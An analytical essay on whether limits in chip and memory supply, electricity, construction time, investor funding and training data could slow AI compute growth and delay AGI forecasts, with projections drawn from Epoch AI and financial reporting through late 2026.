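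Chip production is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of the chip industry's output. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total only tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation.

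The leading AI companies can't increase their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. If they start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will need all of it by about mid-2031. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, that date moves up to mid-2029. Other companies will also want some, so the leaders should reach their limit sooner. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, even if shortages don't get worse.

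Growth would continue, however. Epoch AI also estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, a constant budget will buy about 1.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training: electricity, chip production, data and the "latency wall", which arises because the steps of a training run must happen in order and each takes some minimum time. The Decoder reported that the study found a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the biggest obstacles. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

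Grok 4's training used about a four-hundredth of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, developers would reach 2 × 10^29 in spring 2029. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would reach it in early 2032. No known training run has been large enough to test the latency wall. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again judged that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with investor sentiment and tight regulation.

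### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which holds the data close by. Advanced packaging joins the two with very short, dense connections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three as in tight supply since 2023, though which of them is scarcest has changed over time.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes the logic dies, does most of the packaging. It responded by expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to figures Epoch AI collected from industry analysts. Packaging is still in strong demand, but it is no longer the main bottleneck.

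The shortage then moved to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and newer AI chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as its H200. In August, Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 supply. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that by October SK Hynix had signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and warned that the shortage could last through 2030. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites analysts who expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027.

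SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long memory shortage, because they then sign long contracts at high prices. It kept about 80% of its record quarterly revenue as operating profit, which gives it and its rivals a strong reason to build factories. Most of the new factories will open in 2027 or 2028. Supply can also grow rapidly during a shortage, for example by doubling while demand triples. During the memory shortage, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

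Advanced logic will probably be the next bottleneck. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. But that can't continue for long, because without new factories, even taking every advanced wafer would increase their supply only about eightfold, or a little more if each wafer yielded more computing power.

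TSMC is constructing and equipping about 20 of those factories at once, when it used to build four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The company has told investors that capacity for its newest process will more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary. A further factory in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028. These plans would support fast growth until about 2028, but they don't guarantee it into the 2030s.

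### Reliance on Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, most of them in Taiwan. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," the market analyst Zavier Wong said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could therefore halt most of the supply within weeks.

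TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and its second in Japan in 2028. These factories will reduce the risk, but they cannot replace all of those in Taiwan. If production in Taiwan stopped, chips already in data centres would keep working, so AI companies could continue their research, but their computing power would barely grow until manufacturers rebuilt the supply. Forecasters who extend a smooth trend ignore this possibility, so accounting for it should make a late date somewhat more likely.

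### Electricity

The best-known warning about electricity comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI paper that tracked more than 500 AI supercomputers. It projects that by June 2030 the leading system would need two million AI chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors (quoted in PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*).

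Demand for electricity is also growing beyond the largest sites. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Worldwide, AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving customers each use about a third. Companies can serve customers from many smaller sites, wherever power is available, so a local power shortage mainly affects the largest training runs.

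A site that needs a gigawatt from the public grid also needs new lines and transformers, so some developers build their own gas power stations. They then have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, a leading maker, expects to have at least 150 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). Its chief executive said this would effectively sell out its production through 2032. The company plans to make 30 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030. It also bought Prolec, a transformer maker, this year and expects Prolec's factories to produce substantially more in 2028.

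As a rough calculation, suppose AI draws 30 gigawatts today and its needs double each year. The world would have to add 30 gigawatts for AI in 2027, 60 in 2028 and 120 in 2029. The last figure is four times GE Vernova's planned turbine output for 2030, and utilities and other industries want turbines too. Other manufacturers, solar farms with batteries and existing power stations can all help, but yearly doubling would strain the whole power industry by about 2029.

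Until then, electricity looks manageable. GE Vernova's prices for new gas contracts are only 10–20% higher than at the end of 2025, a modest rise for a product with a queue of several years. SoftBank has also contracted the company to supply almost 8 gigawatts of equipment to a single site in Ohio, with most deliveries from 2028. If the project goes ahead, that site alone will have nearly the 9 gigawatts that seemed daunting in 2025.

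### Building time

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates how long a company must wait for more computing power as its total investment grows.

| What the company needs | Scale of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
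| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new computing capacity. Longer waits slow growth because investors prefer to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for the next. If OpenAI's growth at the time had continued, a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment would have been reached around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 after allowing for the longer waits.

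So far, growth has been faster than this argument implied. OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, but Epoch AI now puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have computing power equal to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

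Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The next site due to beat it is Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million in October 2027. That would be only about four months behind the trend, though the gap between the two sites looks like a bigger slowdown because Colossus 2 was ahead of the trend.

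An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 30% of that. At that rate, Colossus 2 could perform about 10^28 operations in nine months, twenty times as many as it took to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations in that time would take the equivalent of 28 million H100s. If the record keeps doubling every seven months after Hyperion, a site that large will exist by autumn 2029 and could finish the run in mid-2030. The 2024 projection is still achievable, but only if the industry keeps almost exactly to its present pace for three more years.

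### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as companies can run experiments. If so, slower growth in computing power reduces progress twice, because companies train smaller models and also discover fewer improvements. The growth rates are related as follows:

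growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, and λ/β is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows when computing power for experiments grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if computing power grows fourfold a year, which matches METR's long-run trend. If computing power grows 1.5-fold a year, each doubling takes almost two years.

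They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same methods. The horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028.

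| Milestone | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Slower growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The last row uses a version of the formula that reflects the levelling-off among the larger models.

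The projected dates are already outdated, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the seven-month doubling time and recent models' horizons have doubled roughly twice as fast. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so horizon growth sped up without a matching rise in the growth of computing power. This contradicts a strict version of the formula. A one-time shift of computing power into reinforcement learning could explain the speed-up, and the formula might then hold again once the shift is complete.

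Faster progress also means that AI will reach fewer milestones after the slowdown. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 16 hours. AI would reach the same success rate on one-month tasks in early 2027 if task length doubles at METR's fastest rate, or in early 2028 at its long-run rate. Both dates are too early for the slowdown in OpenAI's projections to cause much delay.

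### A worked example

If computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of 2.5, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes three years. If growth in computing power falls to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what constant spending would buy, while algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows 3.75-fold a year and the same gain takes 5.2 years.

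If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take much longer, at 10.3 years. On a logarithmic scale, 1.5-fold annual growth in compute is only 29% as fast as fourfold growth. Algorithms slowed by the same proportion would contribute a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 2.5, so effective compute would roughly double each year.

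The next table shows when developers would reach a milestone if the slowdown begins at the end of 2029. The date depends on how much more effective compute the milestone requires than developers had at the end of 2026.

| Gain needed | No slowdown | Only computing power slows | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 10,000 times | End of 2030 | Autumn 2031 | Mid-2033 |
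| 100,000 times | End of 2031 | Mid-2033 | Late 2036 |
| 1 million times | End of 2032 | Early 2035 | Spring 2040 |
| 10 million times | End of 2033 | End of 2036 | Autumn 2043 |

The slowdown does not affect a milestone that needs a thousandfold gain, but it can delay one that needs a millionfold gain by more than seven years, so it lowers the chance that AGI arrives in any given year. A forecaster who has no idea how much effective compute AGI requires might give each further tenfold gain a 10% chance of being enough. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, that means a 10% chance each year. After the slowdown, the yearly chance drops to about 6% if algorithms keep improving at the same rate and 3% if they don't.

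### Progress without more computing power

The difference between 6% and 3% depends on whether algorithms can keep improving when computing power grows slowly. Nobody has seen this happen with modern AI, because computing power and algorithms have always improved together. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could plausibly keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this cannot happen. When they also let the number of human researchers affect progress, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so more human staff would not help much.

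Companies can also get more work from the chips they have. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. This makes it cheaper to serve customers and to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. But demand for AI's output has been growing faster than the capacity to produce it, so customers may use most of the gain.

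Training could also take a larger share of each company's chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that only a tenth of research computing power goes to training and the rest to experiments. A company could therefore keep making its largest training runs bigger for a year or two after growth in its total computing power slowed, but it could do this only once and would run fewer experiments.

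The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretraining run, disappointed in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Progress continued through reinforcement learning, but that also needs a lot of computing power, and total computing power kept growing quickly.

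The simplest reply is that the milestone may come before growth in computing power slows. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the supply of chips and electricity is unlikely to slow the leading companies much before 2028. A slowdown would delay later forecasts much more. In the worked example, a forecast of the end of 2032, based on current growth rates, moves to 2035, or to 2040 if progress in algorithms slows as well.

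## Whether investors will keep paying

Companies can build more chip factories and power stations if somebody pays for them, so growth in computing power may end for lack of money well before it reaches any physical limit. If one training run costs $1 billion and each generation of models costs four times as much as the last, the sixth generation costs about $1 trillion. Even the richest technology companies could not pay that out of a year's profits, so they would have to convince outside investors that the model would earn the money back.

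AI could be improving quickly in 2028 and still earn too little to pay for the next expansion, so this argument for longer timelines doesn't depend on any weakness in the technology.

### Spending as a share of world output

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta pay for much of the construction. Their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. The plans had grown since February, when Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) was published.

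World output is about $120 trillion, so $740 billion is roughly 0.6% of it. The table shows when the four companies' spending would first exceed 1%, 3% and 10% of world output if that output grows 5% a year in dollars. The last column assumes chips' performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, as it has since 2023.

| Yearly growth in spending | Passes 1% | Passes 3% | Passes 10% | Yearly growth in new computing power |
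|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2030 | 2038 | 2047 | 1.8-fold |
| 40% | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2.1-fold |
| 60% | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2.4-fold |
| 80% | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2.7-fold |

The starting figure is imprecise because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out every other company. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion for all AI chips and data centres would bring the dates forward by about six months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

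About a quarter of the world's output goes to investment, including housing, roads and machinery. AI spending would take about an eighth of that investment at 3% of output, and two-fifths at 10%. The world could probably manage 3% if AI were clearly profitable. Reaching 10% would mean much less investment in almost everything else, unless AI had already begun to make the world much richer. AI spending can therefore grow at this year's rate for perhaps three more years. Bank analysts already expect growth to slow to about 40% in 2027, which would bring spending to almost $1.2 trillion, according to CFi.CN's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

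### Promises and cash

The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reported Bloomberg's count for the same four companies in July. Alphabet accounted for about $900 billion, nine times as much as a year earlier. By late October, Bloomberg's total had passed $3 trillion with Oracle included. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

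Much of this does not yet appear as debt in the companies' accounts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis of seven companies, including Nvidia. The analysis found roughly $3 trillion of commitments off the companies' balance sheets, in addition to the $770 billion in debt and leases already recorded there.

Until recently the companies could pay for construction with cash from their own businesses. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and capital spending. The four largest spenders had $163 billion of it in 2025, according to Mint's *Big Tech’s spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026). TechSpot's *Google records its first negative free cash flow since going public* (2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first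 time since the company went public in 2004. Meta's turned negative in the third quarter. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is in no danger of running out of money soon.

The analysts CFi.CN cites expect the four companies' combined free cash flow to be about –$64 billion in 2026 and –$186 billion in 2028. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that forecasters expect yearly capital spending at five companies, again including Oracle, to rise between 2025 and 2027 by $1.57 for every extra dollar their operations bring in. The companies must get the difference from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

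### What AI developers earn

AI companies can also fund themselves with revenue from customers instead of investors' money. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November. At those rates, the two companies together earn about $130 billion a year.

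Reports in July had put their combined figure at about $100 billion. That was probably too high, given Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

The case for continued investment starts with the rapid growth of AI revenue. In 2025 Erdil expected this growth to slow with every doubling. Todd found that growth had sped up at the leading developers, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic caused most of the acceleration, and Todd asked whether the company could keep growing tenfold a year once it had overtaken OpenAI and had less market share left to win.

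So far it has not. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, a rate of about fivefold a year. OpenAI's has barely moved since September and is about 20% below the company's target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. If OpenAI's revenue was flat through October, the two companies' combined revenue grew about 8% that month, or 2.6-fold a year. That is slower than in any period Todd examined. However, one month is weak evidence, and much of OpenAI's shortfall came from a slow start for its GPT-6.2 model, so a better model could reverse it.

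Anthropic at least comes close to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its computing costs jumped. Both amounts are small compared with its quarterly sales of $17 billion.

### The revenue needed to justify the commitments

Suppose the $3 trillion of commitments must earn investors 10% a year, and that electricity, staff and research take 40% of revenue. On these rough assumptions, the amount customers would have to pay depends on how long the assets keep earning.

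| Years of useful life | Yearly payment to investors | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $690 billion | $1.15 trillion |
| 10 | $490 billion | $810 billion |
| 15 | $390 billion | $660 billion |

Chips last about six years and buildings much longer, so the true figures are probably close to those in the middle row. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn between a ninth and a fifth of the amounts in the last column. If their revenue doubles every year, it will reach those amounts between spring 2029 and early 2030. If it grows 50% a year, it will get there in late 2030 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2032, and many of the chips companies are buying now will be obsolete by then.

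This overstates the burden on the two developers, because the large companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and sell AI of their own. Microsoft said this year that its AI business was earning more than $37 billion a year.

Anthropic has separately committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Adding this to the $3 trillion would double-count some spending, because Google and Amazon expect to recover part of their own spending from Anthropic's payments. The commitment is risky because it equals 11 years of Anthropic's revenue at October's rate, and the company can meet it only if it grows a great deal more.

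### How a loss of confidence could stop construction

Accounting rules delay the effect of spending on profits. A company that buys a server deducts the price from its profits gradually over the server's expected life, a process called depreciation. In an example from Mint, if Alphabet spends $180 billion in a year and 60% of it goes on servers, the servers cost $108 billion. Spread over six years, that takes $18 billion off each year's profit, compared with total depreciation of $21 billion in 2025.

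While spending grows quickly, profits reflect only a small part of it, because the company spreads the cost of its servers over several years as depreciation. Those charges continue even if the company stops buying. If better chips made the servers worthless after three years, the yearly charge would double to $36 billion. Reported profits would fall just as investors were asking whether the spending was worthwhile, and managers could most easily reassure them by canceling new orders.

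Debt makes the problem more urgent, because companies must repay lenders whether or not customers arrive. Oracle is the most exposed of the large companies. In the year to May 2026 it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects and generated $32 billion from its operations, according to Khaleej Times, and it planned to raise $45–50 billion through debt and new shares. A company in that position has to slow its spending as soon as lenders refuse to lend more or ask for much higher interest.

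The trouble can also spread to companies that have borrowed nothing. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on outside funding to buy chips. If those suppliers lost that funding, they might deliver computing power late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all.

Circular deals make the companies depend even more on one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of a growing company, but no outside customer has paid for anything. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Nvidia has backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion.

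Google and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic and own large stakes in the company. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, Google's stake was worth about $149 billion and Amazon's about $159 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If Anthropic's share price halved, the two would lose about $154 billion on paper. Anthropic would then find it harder to raise the money it has promised to pay them, so they could also lose a major customer.

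### Railways and telecoms

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s shows how large an investment boom can get. Railway companies expanded the network from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850. Their investment peaked in 1847 at around 7% of national output. Share prices had already begun to fall by then, and investment dropped by roughly three-quarters over the next four years or so. It did not approach its 1847 peak again until the 1860s. Trains kept running, though, and many lines begun during the boom opened after it ended.

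American telecoms companies went through something similar around 2000. They laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Their yearly investment peaked at almost $120 billion in 2000, fell by about half by 2003, and was still below that peak in dollar terms 20 years later. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% and took 15 years to recover. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers money to buy their products, and lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed.

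In both booms, investors were right about the technology but expected it to pay off too soon. A forecaster can therefore believe that AI will transform the world and still expect a decade of low investment before it does.

In 2002 companies were using only a small fraction of the new fibre, whereas AI companies are short of chips. Todd reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting computing power had risen 30% in four months, although it normally falls about 30% a year. A crash caused by unused capacity therefore looks less likely for now. Fibre lasts for decades, so later internet companies could use what bankrupt companies had laid. But chips bought in 2026 will be of little use by the mid-2030s, so a long pause in investment would leave AI developers with much less usable hardware.

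### The market fall and Anthropic's share sale

Investors' confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. By 16 November the Nasdaq had fallen more than 10% from its October record, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026). An index of chip makers had lost almost a third of its value since June. Jensen Huang's recent resignation as head of Nvidia and expectations of higher interest rates caused part of the fall, and these had little to do with demand for AI.

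Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Nasdaq ended the month down 3.8%, even after a strong recovery in the last week. It cites Goldman Sachs analysts who found that about two-thirds of executive teams at major American companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence of higher productivity. If these companies see no benefit from AI, they will eventually stop paying for it.

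Anthropic held its initial public offering, the largest in history, in the same month. It priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reports proceeds of $119.5 billion, including $26.0 billion from seven companies, among them Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and TSMC. Circular finance therefore supplied just over a fifth of the money, and other investors paid the rest while the market was falling.

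Anthropic itself received about $118 billion from the sale, which covers 13% of its commitments. The sale shows that the best-performing developer can still raise enormous sums, but not that the whole industry can. According to Business Standard, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. When news of its missed target came out on 4 December, the Nasdaq 100 closed 2.6% lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). The broader S&P 500 was still up about 6.5% on the year.

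### Whether revenue could pay for further growth

Optimists can reply that better AI will pay for itself. The four largest cloud companies had about $2.3 trillion of signed customer orders in August, and analysts expected demand to exceed new capacity for some time. But much of that backlog comes from AI developers, and Anthropic's commitments alone equal about two-fifths of it. Whether the developers can pay for these orders depends on their future sales.

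Todd offers a better reason to expect high returns. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $2 an hour, while a typical American office worker earns around $50. Todd guesses that if AI could fully replace such a worker within the next four years, computing power would be scarce enough for its price to rise towards that wage. The same chip might then earn 25 times as much, and $3 trillion of commitments would look cheap. But AI would have to become that capable before investors lose patience. If it instead automates office work one occupation at a time, as the sceptics expect, the high returns will come too late to pay for this round of building.

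A crash would hardly affect a forecast of AGI in 2027, because Anthropic has already raised its money and next year's chips are already on order. It could push later forecasts back by several years. Suppose AGI will arrive once the industry can buy 100 times as much new computing power per year as it buys in 2028. If spending grows 40% a year and chips keep improving at their current rate, AGI would arrive around 2034.

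If spending instead halves after 2028, as it did in telecoms, and then stays flat, the date moves to about 2041. If it starts growing 40% a year again after five flat years, the date is about 2037. Better algorithms would make all three dates earlier, though slower growth in computing power might slow the research that produces those algorithms.

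## Whether training data runs short

Companies that can pay for more chips still need more data to train on, and people write new text slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. If text ran out, extra chips would improve models less, and AI progress could slow even if investors kept paying for them.

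### How much text a larger model needs

Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law, which predicts performance from model size and training data, to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other letters are constants. If a company enlarges its model but not its data, only the middle term shrinks, so the loss cannot fall below the sum of the other two.

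Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. For a given C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as models grow. The values in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), with α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, give a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

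Combining that ratio with C = 6ND gives D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 41 trillion tokens and two trillion parameters if it were all pretraining. A run 100 times larger would need about 410 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters. The run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens.

The ratio of 20 is only a guide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which models trained on better text needed fewer tokens per parameter. Developers often go well above 20 because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

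### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) first predicted that developers would use up high-quality public text by 2024. The paper's 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be more useful than collections of books and papers, and that a model could read the same text several times with little loss.

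The revised estimate starts from Google's index of about 250 billion pages, which contain roughly 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10–40% of web text was good enough to use after duplicates were removed. After allowing for training on the same text more than once, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the team estimated an 80% chance that the largest would match the stock between 2026 and 2032.

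Training sets have since grown more slowly than that, at least among developers who publish the figure. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which would have grown to 86 trillion by 2026 at the old rate. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for its larger model. The increase since Llama 3 is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that pace a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032. The leading American companies keep their figures secret and may be much closer to the limit.

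AI also improved very quickly during those two years, so slower growth in text has not held it back much so far.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest way round a shortage is to repeat the data. Each full pass through a training set is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training for about four epochs works almost as well as using fresh text, and that gains continue to roughly 16 epochs but have ended by 40.

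Larger models may get less from repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and measured how much fresh text each repeated token was worth. With more epochs, the value levels off at a ceiling, which is lower for larger models. The table applies their fitted formula at 20 tokens per parameter.

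| Model size | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 4 times the original text |
| 3 billion | 2.1 times |
| 7 billion | 1.5 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 times |

Only the first row lies within the range they tested, and the last extends the formula to a model over 1,600 times larger. If the formula held at that size, the 300 trillion figure would be too high, because Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition multiplies the useful text by up to five.

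Better training methods may let models learn more from limited data. Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens and found that ordinary training eventually overfits, meaning the model memorises its examples and gets worse at new text. They prevented this by penalising large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Together, these changes would need 5.17 times less data to match the best result of ordinary training, which already included repeating the data. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold reduction in the data needed, using an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens.

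The data a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so needing a fifth as much data would let the same text support a run with about 25 times the compute. That is two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, not counting the extra computation that ensembles use. But DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times larger than the one Kim and colleagues used, and nobody has published a test of these methods near that scale.

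A company can also enlarge its model without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains from this could equal those from about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before leveling off.

### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed text would roughly quadruple the stock of training data, but this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year.

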